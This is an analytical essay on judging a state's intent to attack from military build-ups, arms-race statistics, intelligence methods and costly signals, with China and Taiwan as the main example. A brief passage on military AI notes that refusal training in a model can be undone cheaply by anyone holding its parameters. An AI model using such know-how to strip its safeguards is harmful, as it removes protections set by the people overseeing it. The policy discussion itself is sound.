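The build-up nearly rules out the possibility that the state has no interest in being able to attack. But it hardly separates planning from hedging, where the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, because both kinds of government need the same ships, trained marines and rehearsals. Commentators who see a real landing force and conclude that it isn't only for disaster relief are often right, but they are wrong if they assume that a planned attack is the only other explanation.

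A new step in a build-up is evidence of a plan to attack only if it would be wasteful for a state that merely wants to keep the option. Ships last for decades, so such a state loses little by buying them early. A mobilised force is expensive to keep ready and begins to wear out within weeks, so a state without a plan normally has no reason to mobilise until a crisis comes. An observer should therefore expect the estimated likelihood of a plan to stay fairly low for years and then jump, possibly only weeks before an attack. A late jump does not necessarily mean that analysts missed earlier signs.

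Equipment that is useful for only one purpose can raise the ratio earlier. Suppose a state builds barges that are good for unloading tanks across a beach and little else. A state with a plan to invade would build them with probability 0.6, a hedger with probability 0.2, and a state with no interest in invading never would. Averaged over the two kinds of state without a plan, the probability is 0.1, so the ratio is 6 and the estimate rises from 5 per cent to 24, a much larger change than the ships produced. The barges rule out a state with no interest in invading, but the other 76 per cent is all hedging. A hedger that wants a real option to invade will eventually need barges too.

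### Choosing the starting estimate

Two observers can agree on every likelihood ratio and still disagree about the danger because they started with different estimates. With the combined ratio of 18 for build-up and mobilisation, an observer who starts at 1 per cent ends at 15 per cent, one who starts at 5 ends at 49, and one who starts at 20 ends at 82. Many disagreements about what China's new ships mean probably come from different starting estimates.

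An estimate also needs to state the period it covers. A 5 per cent chance each year, independent from year to year, amounts to about a 40 per cent chance over a decade.

The usual advice is to begin with a base rate, which is how often the event happens in comparable cases. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) covers 161 countries over 75 years and finds that countries were involved in a conflict with another state in 3 per cent of country-years, using a low threshold of 25 battle deaths a year. The figure also includes countries that were attacked and every later year of a long war, so the chance that a given state starts a new war in a given year must be lower.

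Unlike most pairs of countries, however, China and Taiwan have something to fight about, so their own history is a closer comparison. China has not attempted a landing on Taiwan's main island in the 77 years since the People's Republic began. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating the probability of an event that has never happened, adds one imaginary year with an invasion and one without, which gives 1/79, or about 1.3 per cent a year. But for most of those years China could not have made the crossing against opposition, so the absence of an invasion is only weak evidence about what its leaders would do with a fleet that could.

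A reasonable starting estimate for a hostile pair of states with a live territorial dispute is therefore probably somewhere between one and a few per cent a year, and a more precise figure would be indefensible. The observer should also check whether that estimate already takes the build-up into account. Someone who starts at 10 per cent partly because the rival is arming, and then raises the estimate for the same reason, has counted the same evidence twice.

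### What arms-race studies found

Political scientists have long counted how often military build-ups come before wars, which should give some idea of the likelihood ratios. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a curve to each power's arms spending to estimate how fast that spending was growing before the dispute. He then multiplied the two powers' growth rates to get an index that would be high only if both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

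If that were the normal pattern, a mutual build-up would be an excellent warning, but critics soon doubted it. Multiplying growth rates can produce a high score when one state is arming very fast and the other only modestly, so some of the arms races may have been one-sided. Most of the disputes that ended in war also came from the two world wars, which Wallace had divided into separate disputes between pairs of countries. Counting these pairs separately repeats the mistake of the ten annual ship reports, because the pairs that fought in 1914 were not independent cases.

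Diehl (1983), in a reply also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate the result for major powers between 1816 and 1970, using a different index and a different coding of disputes. Only 25 per cent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 per cent of the wars came after periods without one. Allowing for one-sided build-ups, or for differences between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, did not restore the relationship. In one version of the count, which covers 86 disputes, 3 of the 13 that followed an arms race became wars, as did 9 of the other 73.

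*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) tried to settle the matter by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. The relationship between arms races and escalation to war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and dropping the controversial pairs of states from the world wars made little difference. One test applied Diehl's own index to 257 disputes between major states. Of the 53 disputes with an arms race, 14 became wars, compared with 17 of the 204 without one.

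These counts yield likelihood ratios. In Wallace's data, an arms race preceded 23 of the 26 wars (88 per cent) but only 5 of the 73 disputes that stopped short of war (7 per cent), a ratio of about 13. The other counts give much smaller ratios.

| Study | Disputes with an arms race that became wars | Disputes without one that became wars | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | about 13 |
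| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | about 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | about 2.6 |

Sample's figure is the most believable of the three because it held up under so many changes of method. It is closer to Diehl's than their dispute suggests, and both are close to the invented 1.9 in the worked example. But the resemblance is partly luck, because these studies measure the chance that a dispute becomes a war, whereas the observer wants to know whether a particular state plans to attack. States that expect to be attacked also arm, so a build-up can be better evidence that war is coming than that the state arming will start it. Britain and France, for example, rearmed before 1939, but Germany started the war.

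The choice of cases can reverse the result. All three studies start with disputes, so they leave out every quarrel that a build-up prevented. In a hypothetical set of 200 pairs of rivals, 100 arm and 100 do not. The pairs that arm have 10 disputes, 3 of which become wars, while the pairs that do not arm have 40 disputes, 6 of which become wars. A researcher who looks only at disputes would find that arming doubles the risk of war, from 15 per cent to 30, but looking at all the pairs would show that it halves the risk, from 6 per cent to 3.

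Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, addressed this problem by identifying arms races between 1816 and 1993 among "strategic rivals", pairs of states that regard each other as threatening competitors, whether or not a dispute followed. Arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, whereas successful deterrence should have made disputes less likely. This is good evidence against the idea that earlier studies had merely missed cases where deterrence worked. But the study covers only rivals, and a build-up by a state with no rival may mean much less.

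The findings also depend on how long after an arms race researchers look for war. Sample found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had counted as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), Sample extended the work to disputes involving smaller states. Over the whole period studied, mutual build-ups raised the risk of war between two major states and between two minor ones, but not between a major and a minor state. Territorial disputes were much more likely to escalate than others. The period of history also matters, since the pattern among major states disappeared after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons may explain this, but major states also fought hardly any wars with each other after 1945, so there was little chance for a pattern to appear.

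Researchers still disagree about why build-ups are associated with wars. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) asked for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious (if hostility causes both the arming and the war). The "steps to war" thesis holds that territorial disputes seldom lead to war unless policies such as arms build-ups escalate them. Critics reply that states arm because they already expect war. *Anticipating War?* (2016) concluded from the historical record that states do anticipate war, but called this finding theoretically trivial for wars over continuing territorial conflicts.

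An observer who only wants to estimate the danger can ignore much of the argument about causes, because a build-up can be a sign of coming conflict without causing it. Benmelech and Monteiro warned that their estimates were likely to exaggerate any harmful effect of military spending, because governments spend more when they expect to fight. An observer trying to detect an attack is looking for that expectation. Yet even without removing its influence, Benmelech and Monteiro found no significant relationship between a rise in a country's spending and its risk of conflict in the short run.

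Their result is mainly about civil wars, which were eight times as common in their data as conflicts between states, and defence budgets cover pensions as well as offensive equipment such as landing craft. The difference between democracies and autocracies is more suggestive. A 12 per cent rise in spending went with a 3.6 per cent lower long-run chance of conflict in democracies and a 0.84 per cent higher chance in autocracies, both relative to the average. The increase for autocracies is so small that it gives an observer little reason to treat an autocracy's larger budget, by itself, as a sign that it plans to attack.

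### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies seldom ask analysts to write down likelihood ratios. Many teach the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He wanted to stop analysts from picking a favourite explanation and then collecting evidence that fits it. The analyst makes a table with a column for each plausible hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. Items that fit every hypothesis equally well can be dropped. The analyst judges the hypothesis with the least evidence against it to be the most likely, even if others have more evidence in their favour. The analyst then checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items and lists future events that would change it.

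| Evidence | Attack within a year | Hedging | Disaster relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landing fleet has grown for ten years | C | C | C |
| Marines rehearse landings under fire | C | C | I |
| Leaders refuse to rule out force | C | C | I |
| Reservists are still at home | I | C | C |
| **Items against** | **1** | **0** | **2** |

The table is useful for showing that the growing fleet, which probably started the argument, does not help distinguish the three explanations, while the reservists do. But hedging comes out ahead partly because a hedger might do almost anything short of attacking, so almost no evidence counts against it. Bayes' rule handles this better, because a hypothesis that allows many different outcomes has to assign each a lower probability.

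The letters also discard information. An item with probability 0.95 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under another would get a C in both columns. The loss is small for one item, but five independent items of that strength should together multiply the odds by about 25. The table also has no place for the starting estimate, and its separate rows make it easy to forget that two items may have the same cause.

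*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment testing whether the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) helps in practice. The participants were 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, half of whom were randomly chosen to receive a half-day of ACH training. All 50 then judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent) and how common each of twelve characteristics was in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that he came from the Conda, who make up 30 per cent of the population. Analysts who looked only at population would have picked the largest tribe, the Dengo. On the twelve characteristics alone, the smallest tribe looks about as likely as the Conda, so the analysts needed both kinds of information.

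Nine of the 25 analysts trained in ACH chose correctly, as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Blind guessing would have produced about six in each group. Only 3 of the ACH group used the population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained group, which is worrying for using the method on rare events such as invasions. The training did make analysts more likely to consider which evidence was most diagnostic (20 of the ACH group, against 8 of the other) and to test how sensitive their conclusions were (15 against 1). But just 5 followed the central instruction to rely only on inconsistent evidence, so the experiment tested how analysts use ACH more than it tested the method Heuer designed.

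The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy. The puzzle was also much tidier than real intelligence work, because it contained no lies and left out no hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues replied that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messier one. That is plausible but not certain, since a checklist might help most when there is a lot of confusing material to organise.

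Later experiments tried to fill some of these gaps. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) gave people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to an analyst's normal work, and found that ACH did not make their probabilities more coherent. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues) tried the method on 191 law students weighing a criminal case against a main suspect. Across the six experiments so far, ACH as a whole has improved judgement little or not at all and may sometimes have made it worse, although parts of it may help.

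Simple arithmetic has a better record. In experiments, estimates became more accurate when researchers adjusted each person's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged several people's answers. But averaging cannot correct an error that all the analysts share, such as a belief that the harbour is too shallow for torpedoes.

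## Defensive build-ups that look offensive, and signals of peaceful intent

A build-up is weak evidence of a planned attack partly because governments that feel threatened also buy ships and missiles, for their own protection. Their neighbours see weapons that could reach them and buy more of their own. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. It can leave two states heavily armed against each other when neither government wants a war.

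*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the standard account of why defensive build-ups look offensive. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states can seldom protect themselves without threatening others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its imports, and such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, saw only the German fleet as a threat. He told the king that if it became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain "any nearer to Berlin". Jervis agreed that Germany was building its fleet against Britain, but thought the British overlooked why Germany also felt threatened. The Germans knew that in any quarrel the Royal Navy could seize their colonies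 and merchant ships.

### Jervis's four situations

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own.

This affects arms races by changing how much a state must spend to offset its rival's weapons. Suppose each state can offset a dollar of the other's new weapons by spending 50 cents. If one state adds $100 million of weapons, its rival offsets them with $50 million, the first state answers with $25 million, and so on. The race fades out after the two have added about $133 million and $67 million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, each round of spending is larger than the last, growing from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million, and the race stops only when one state is unable or unwilling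 to continue.

If the side that strikes first in a crisis is likely to win, even a government that prefers peace has a reason to attack before its rival does.

The other factor is whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the interwar disarmament talks, thought they could not, because whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thought observers could often judge whether a weapon was more useful for attack or for defence. Forts and fixed guns cannot occupy a neighbour's territory, while heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery are especially good at breaking through forts. But he conceded that some cases are hard. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

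Combining the two gives four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous case: states that want only safety buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first | The dilemma is milder, because a state can protect itself without frightening others very much |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Aggression may succeed, but peaceful states can arm differently and get some warning | The safest case: peaceful states build defences, and aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy |

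Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the top right. Observers there learn little from the kind of weapons a state buys, but they may learn something from the quantity. In January 1939, Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. He was right to be suspicious, but Jervis warned that this inference often fails. States underestimate how threatening they look to others, so a government may order weapons it considers barely adequate without realising that a rival finds them excessive.

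Leaders can also misjudge which situation they are in. In 1914 they acted on the belief that attack had a large advantage, but the war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis argued that Europe would have been in the safest of the four situations if its governments had understood the weapons they already had.

In the bottom right, buying offensive forces would be strong evidence of a plan to attack, because few states without such a plan would buy them. But some peaceful states do want offensive forces, because they may need to retake territory lost at the start of a war, which is the reason Japan gives for its amphibious brigade, or may have promised to attack if someone invades an ally.

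Taiwan's shore-based anti-ship missiles can alarm Beijing even though they can only sink an invasion fleet, not occupy territory. Thomas Christensen, an American specialist on China, explained in 1999 that China fears Taiwan will declare independence, and that better defences make this safer for Taiwan to do. Jervis's scheme works best when both sides could accept the existing borders, but China and Taiwan disagree about whether there is a border between them at all.

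### Safety and greed

Charles Glaser, in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), distinguished states that would run risks only for their own security from "greedy" states, which would run risks for territory, wealth or prestige even if they were already safe. Reassurance may persuade a frightened state to stop its build-up, but it may encourage a greedy one. Some states are both greedy and frightened, so a threat that deters them can also make them arm faster.

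Knowing a state's motive does not settle whether it intends to attack. According to Jervis, the French government in 1799 wanted only to protect the republic and its satellites from invasion. It believed this required quickly defeating members of the coalition against it, so it went on the offensive. An analyst who concludes that China is driven mainly by insecurity therefore has not ruled out that it intends to attack.

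### Steps an aggressor would not take

To prove that it wants only safety, a state needs a costly signal, which is an action that a state with other intentions would be unwilling to take. James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), described two ways to send one. A leader can tie hands by making a commitment painful to break later, for example with a public promise, or sink costs by immediately spending resources that can't be recovered. Fearon was mostly interested in how states make threats believable. Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to reassurance and concluded that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are willing to run greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

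A reassuring step distinguishes a peaceful state from an aggressor only if the peaceful state would lose less by taking it than it would gain from being trusted, while the aggressor would lose more than it would gain. Suppose being trusted is worth 5 to the peaceful state, which saves money on arms, and 8 to the aggressor, which gets an unprepared victim.

| Step | Net result for the peaceful state | Net result for the aggressor | Who would take it |
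|---|---|---|---|
| Costs each of them 4 | 5 − 4 = +1 | 8 − 4 = +4 | Both |
| Costs each of them 6 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 8 − 6 = +2 | Only the aggressor |
| Costs each of them 9 | 5 − 9 = −4 | 8 − 9 = −1 | Neither |
| Giving up landing craft, which costs them 3 and 10 | 5 − 3 = +2 | 8 − 10 = −2 | Only the peaceful state |

No step that imposes the same loss on both states can reassure anyone here, because the loss would have to be below 5 for the peaceful state to accept it and above 8 to deter the aggressor. Only an aggressor would want to take the step with a loss of 6, and once observers worked that out, the step would earn no trust and neither state would take it. Giving up landing craft can reassure observers because the aggressor needs them for its invasion, while the peaceful state loses only some insurance and a way to deliver disaster relief.

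Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reached a similar result when they studied how the United States could reassure rivals who fear what it might do with very powerful AI. They argued that an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it will always match any sacrifice the restrained state makes that leaves later choices unchanged. Expensive gestures of goodwill, such as summits or aid packages, therefore deserve suspicion, because they would cost an aggressor no more than anyone else.

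The landing-craft example leaves out hedgers. A hedger that would lose 7 by giving up the craft would refuse, just as the aggressor would. Suppose an observer starts with the estimates from the earlier build-up example: a 5 per cent chance that the state plans to attack, 47.5 per cent that it is hedging or deterring, and 47.5 per cent that it has no interest in invading. If only the uninterested state would give up its craft, a refusal raises the estimated chance of a planned attack from 5 per cent to just under 10. Otherwise, the state is hedging or deterring. China's refusal to scrap its landing ships is therefore poor evidence that it plans to use them, though agreeing to scrap them would be excellent evidence that it does not.

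Even that evidence would weaken over time. If a shipyard can replace the craft in two years, an aggressor that can wait loses much less than 10 by giving them up, and once that loss falls below 8, it will give them up too. The most convincing steps destroy something that is slow to rebuild, in a way the other side can check.

In December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 people and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units. An army would have badly needed those units to invade West Germany but could largely do without them to hold a defensive line. The following April, Dick Cheney, the new American defense secretary, said he guessed that Gorbachev would fail and that someone more hostile would replace him. His worry was reasonable, since the withdrawals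 revealed Gorbachev's intentions and could not bind a successor. But a successor would have needed time to bring the tanks back, and NATO would probably have noticed their return.

### Why reassurance is harder than making threats

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compared states that try to look peaceful with states that try to look determined. A determined state that moves troops to a disputed border pays for the deployment but becomes better able to fight there. A peaceful state that gives up weapons becomes more vulnerable, often to third countries as well as its rival. Peaceful states are therefore reluctant to take large reassuring steps, and aggressors can copy the small ones.

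In the safest of Jervis's four situations, defensive weapons are easy to recognise and cheaper than offensive ones. This helps prevent war, and a peaceful state can buy defences at no sacrifice. But many aggressors would buy them too, so buying defences alone shows observers little about a state's intentions.

Rising powers also have trouble showing that they are peaceful, because an aggressor that expects to be stronger later has reason to cooperate for now. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with institutions led by the United States. Yoder pointed out that a hostile China would have done the same, because cooperation let it keep growing without provoking opposition. If a peaceful China and a hostile one would both have cooperated, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. American observers were right to infer little from China's cooperation, but this also meant a peaceful China had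 little chance to prove itself.

Observers may also not know the motive behind a hostile act. China's pressure in the South China Sea could be motivated by natural resources, national pride, regional military power or control of shipping routes. The first two would matter much less to the United States than the last two. An aggressor has a strong incentive to claim the least worrying motive, as Nazi Germany did when it said it only wanted to unite ethnic Germans.

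Yoder did not conclude that reassurance is impossible. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory experiments based on Kydd's model, in which signals affected people's behaviour in the direction the model predicts. These results give the model's logic some support, but the volunteers faced much lower stakes than national leaders do. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo has also found that leaders often overlook costly signals.

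### Can great powers know each other's intentions?

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at Notre Dame, argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014/15) that great powers can almost never be confident that others' intentions toward them are benign. By intentions he means plans about the threat or use of force over the medium to long term. He summarised the argument in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, from International Security.

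Only a handful of people know those plans, he argued, and they can lie about them. Outsiders therefore look for indirect evidence, which he found weak. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or dominance. A shared ideology did not stop Germany from fighting four other liberal great powers in the First World War. States rarely disarm enough to prove they are peaceful, and joining an institution such as the United Nations does not force a powerful country to obey its rules. Aggressors try to look peaceful, and a state that only wants to deter attack may try to look fierce. Even if a government learned a rival's present plans, new leaders or new circumstances could change them.

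The evidence from the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 is less one-sided than Rosato suggests. He cited it as proof that states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, but Jervis, drawing on the same interwar talks, noted that most countries agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly useful to an attacker. The delegates failed to produce a general definition, but observers can still get useful evidence from a few clear cases.

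Four scholars replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). Glaser and Kydd objected that he had set the standard too high. They argued that a rational state should cooperate if its belief that the other side will reciprocate "exceeds a certain threshold" (quoted in Rostoks, 2017, *Identifying intentions*), which can be well short of near certainty. Mark Haas and John Owen pointed out that states also make major errors about capabilities. If so, a government that stops judging intentions and looks only at forces still faces uncertainty. Haas also argues that leaders judge threats partly by ideology, and fear states whose ideas are far from their own.

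Rosato defended his position in the same exchange. In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), he extended the argument to five supposedly trusting relationships, including those between Britain and the United States around 1900 and between the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He found that the states in all five remained acutely uncertain about each other and therefore competed for security.

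A little arithmetic shows where the two sides really differ. Let *q* be the chance that a rival will reciprocate, *B* the benefit if it does, and *H* the harm if it takes advantage instead. Compared with refusing to cooperate, which counts as zero, cooperation is worthwhile when:

*q* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If the benefit of trusting a peaceful rival is 4 and the harm from trusting an aggressor is 6, a government needs to be only 60 per cent confident that its rival is peaceful. If the harm is 96, because a mistake could mean conquest, it needs to be 96 per cent confident. Suppose it starts at 50 per cent and sees a reassuring step that a peaceful rival is four times as likely to take as an aggressor. Its confidence rises to 80 per cent, which is above the 60 per cent needed in the first case but far below the 96 per cent needed in the second.

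So Rosato is probably right about decisions in which one mistake could destroy a state, because no realistic signal would provide enough confidence. His critics are right about smaller steps, which states can often choose, such as withdrawing some tanks while keeping enough to defend themselves. Rosato's stronger conclusion, that competition between the United States and China is virtually inevitable, requires something beyond a lack of confidence: either signals must hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger, or the harm from a mistake must always be enormous. His five cases show that mistrust survived, but a government can remain mistrustful and still have good reason to lower its estimate.

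Rosato's argument about changing intentions is hard to answer over long periods, since nobody in Washington can know what a Chinese leader will want in 2040. It is much weaker when the question is whether an attack is coming this year, because intentions have less time to change and invasion forces take time to prepare.

Officials in exposed countries seem to look at more than military capabilities when they judge intent. Rostoks interviewed ten senior Latvian decision-makers, who considered Russia's military strength crucial but also judged its intentions from its domestic politics and its breaches of international agreements. Latvia had neglected defence spending after joining NATO in 2004, even while Russia modernised its forces. That neglect does not show that Latvians had read Russia correctly, and they may have expected their allies to protect them.

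### When talk carries information

Most statements of intent are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making them. If a peaceful government and an aggressor would both say "we want peace", hearing it should not change an observer's estimate of the speaker's intent. A statement becomes informative when a liar would lose something by making it.

A government can make a claim more believable when it disputes two issues at once. In a model by Robert Trager, which Yoder describes, a state that admits it cares more about one issue weakens its chances of winning concessions on the other, and accepting that loss makes its claim about the first issue more believable. In the 1960s, for example, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to stand firm over Berlin more credible.

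Public promises can also become harder to break if an audience will punish a leader for breaking them. This works better for threats than for assurances. Voters may resent a leader who threatens a rival and then backs down, but they are less likely to mind if the leader breaks a promise to show restraint. In the experiments Yoder reviews, the penalty for breaking an assurance was smaller than the penalty for backing down from a threat, or there was no penalty at all.

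Governments also misrepresent their intentions, understating their aims when they want to avoid opposition and exaggerating their willingness to fight when they want concessions. Yoder argues that China has moved from understatement towards exaggeration over Taiwan and the South China Sea. If that is right, its recent threats over Taiwan may somewhat overstate its readiness for war, and its earlier silence was weaker evidence of peaceful intent than it seemed.

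*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), the largest recent attempt to infer China's aims from its words, examined 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi. It concluded that China is a status quo power whose limited and enduring aims chiefly concern its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations. An article of the same title in Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, quotes a former Pentagon official who wanted journals to stop publishing studies of China's intentions based on the country's "own propaganda". The newsletter objected that such critics discard half the evidence.

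The method has some merit, because a ruling party must give its officials instructions they can follow, and it cannot easily deceive them for decades without confusing its own policy. But the method also has limits. In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), Ghiselli and Todd Hall argued that counting words can miss important evidence, because Beijing often attacks the United States through euphemisms without naming it. Another objection in the exchange was that China's tolerance for risk has grown with its capabilities, even if its goals have stayed the same.

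The dispute matters less for Taiwan, because Beijing regards the island as part of its own territory. A China that cares only about its borders and sovereignty could still invade. If the findings of Kang and colleagues are correct, they are a good reason to lower the estimated chance that China will try to conquer distant countries, but little reason to lower the estimate for Taiwan.

### Military AI

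Observers can count landing craft, but much of a military AI system's capability lies in software, which its owner can copy or alter in secret. Outsiders can estimate spending, but they can't tell from it what the systems can do or whom their owners might use them against. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025), for example, cites an estimate that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examines costly signals suited to AI, such as public commitments to test models, spending on test facilities, and long-term monitoring of the chips in data centres. Chips are easier to count than software because they are physical, but the same chips can run a translation service or choose targets.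 Patell and Guest explain that a promise not to build a dangerous system would be hard to verify because a rival would have to confirm that the known systems lack the dangerous ability and that no secret ones exist. Developers can also train a system to refuse certain requests, but this is weak proof of a state's restraint because anyone with access to the system's internal parameters can undo the training quickly and at little expense.

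## Signs that separate war preparation from peacetime force-building

An army that is about to attack has to call up reservists, move fuel and ammunition forward and prepare to treat its wounded. It seldom does all of this in peacetime, because doing so is expensive and takes trucks, doctors and workers away from civilian life. American intelligence agencies began listing such steps in about 1948, during the early confrontations with the Soviet Union. Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), shortened from a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s, explains how analysts compile these lists and where they go wrong. Grabo spent 25 years as a researcher for the Watch Committee, an American interagency group that looked for signs of coming attacks.

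### What goes on an indicator list

An indicator is an observable step that a state would probably take before an attack. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, reserved the word "indication" for evidence that a state is taking one of these steps.

Analysts work out some signs of war preparation by logic, since any attacker has to supply its forces, alert or move them, and order them to attack. Other signs come from knowledge of the particular army. If its mobilisation plan takes trucks from local businesses, for example, analysts look for missing trucks. The most useful signs come from what the state did before it last went to war, because those preparations are known to have been real.

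Lists of these signs can be long, since "mobilisation of manpower" alone may be split into a dozen items. Supply and transport usually take up at least as much space as any other subject. An observer might look for shortages of meat and petrol, a lack of freight wagons for civilian customers, reserve depots that suddenly empty, or spare rails and bridge parts beside a railway that an enemy might bomb. Grabo thought that medical supplies might show the greatest difference between peace and war. The drugs an army buys can also hint at where it will go, as when it buys a lot of malaria medicine.

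A surge in training and a sudden halt to it can both indicate preparation for war. Troops need to rehearse an attack, but they may do so months or years ahead, or only to be ready. An army that expects to fight soon cancels routine exercises and keeps its missile crews at their posts instead of sending them to distant firing ranges. Grabo therefore distrusted reports that things looked quiet. Similarly, an unexplained pause in China's landing drills could matter more than another drill.

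She also warned that merely ticking off items "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even a major crisis involves only a small part of the list, and observers see only a small part of that. Suppose a list has 200 items, an invasion requires 50 of them, and outsiders can detect 15. A large exercise might easily produce 15 visible items too, so an observer can infer very little from the total. The steps that would distinguish an invasion from an exercise often come just before the attack, when observers are least likely to learn of them in time.

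The signs on a warning checklist are not independent. One mobilisation order can empty the depots, fill the trains and take doctors from their hospitals. An analyst who counts these as three warnings makes the same mistake as one who counts a single shipbuilding programme as new evidence every year. Grabo preferred a chronology that places each event on the date it happened, not the date the report arrived. Unlike a checklist, a chronology shows when a dozen odd events began in the same week, which may mean that leaders made a decision shortly before.

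Agencies once sorted indicators by how long before an attack they should appear, but largely gave this up. In 1956, the Soviet Union took only a few days to prepare to crush the Hungarian revolt. In 1968, one of its regiments reportedly received ammunition for the invasion of Czechoslovakia more than three months beforehand, then had to return it.

A list of warning signs can also contain the wrong items, as Israel's did before the surprise attack of 1973. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) described a group of American military planners who spent more than 90 minutes trying and failing to agree on what would count as an unmistakable sign of war. Copple concluded that armed forces should make plans that work even when warning is ambiguous. That is sensible, but a country that mobilises on ambiguous evidence may pay for several unnecessary mobilisations, and its neighbour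 may see each one as preparation for an attack.

### Two meanings of "build-up"

Grabo was cautious about indicator lists but put great weight on military evidence. She wrote that an extraordinary build-up is often "the single most important and valid indication of intent", because states do not usually assemble huge forces at great expense without expecting to use them. That remark alone is not enough reason to treat China's shipbuilding as evidence of a coming invasion, because she also doubted that starting a programme to build many submarines is much of a sign that a state will start a war years later. By the 1970s, American agencies had dropped some long-term items of this kind from their lists.

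The two views are compatible if we distinguish force-building from mobilisation. The build-ups that impressed Grabo were mostly mobilisations, whereas building submarines is force-building, and a navy may want them for thirty years of patrols. Grabo looked for departures from normal behaviour, and launching two more submarines is normal for a state that has launched two a year for a decade.

One of her examples, a crash programme to build combat aircraft or landing craft, falls between war preparation and peacetime force-building because it is force-building done in a hurry. She listed it among the steps that states rarely take for show. The speed is informative because a state that is hedging can usually build slowly, while leaders with a date in mind cannot. Even so, she accepted that such a programme might be defensive, and she valued it as a sign largely because it gives other states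 time to prepare.

Her most vivid case is the Allied build-up in Britain before the Normandy landings. She asked readers to imagine the German high command in the spring of 1944 wondering whether the Allies were bluffing or undecided. The idea is absurd, as she meant it to be. But the Allies and Germany had been at war for years, so the Germans were already almost certain that an attack would come. They needed the build-up only to judge when and where. They got the place wrong, expecting the main landing near Calais and keeping strong forces there for weeks after the Allies landed in Normandy.

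Grabo called the example extreme and warned against generalising from it. Yet she also complained that analysts accept military evidence in wartime but resist the same kind of evidence in peacetime, which she attributed to psychology. Her criticism is only partly fair, because an attack is less likely to begin with when the two states are at peace. In the earlier worked example, mobilisation raised an observer's estimate of the chance of attack from 5 per cent to close to 50, but it would raise an initial estimate of 90 per cent to above 99.

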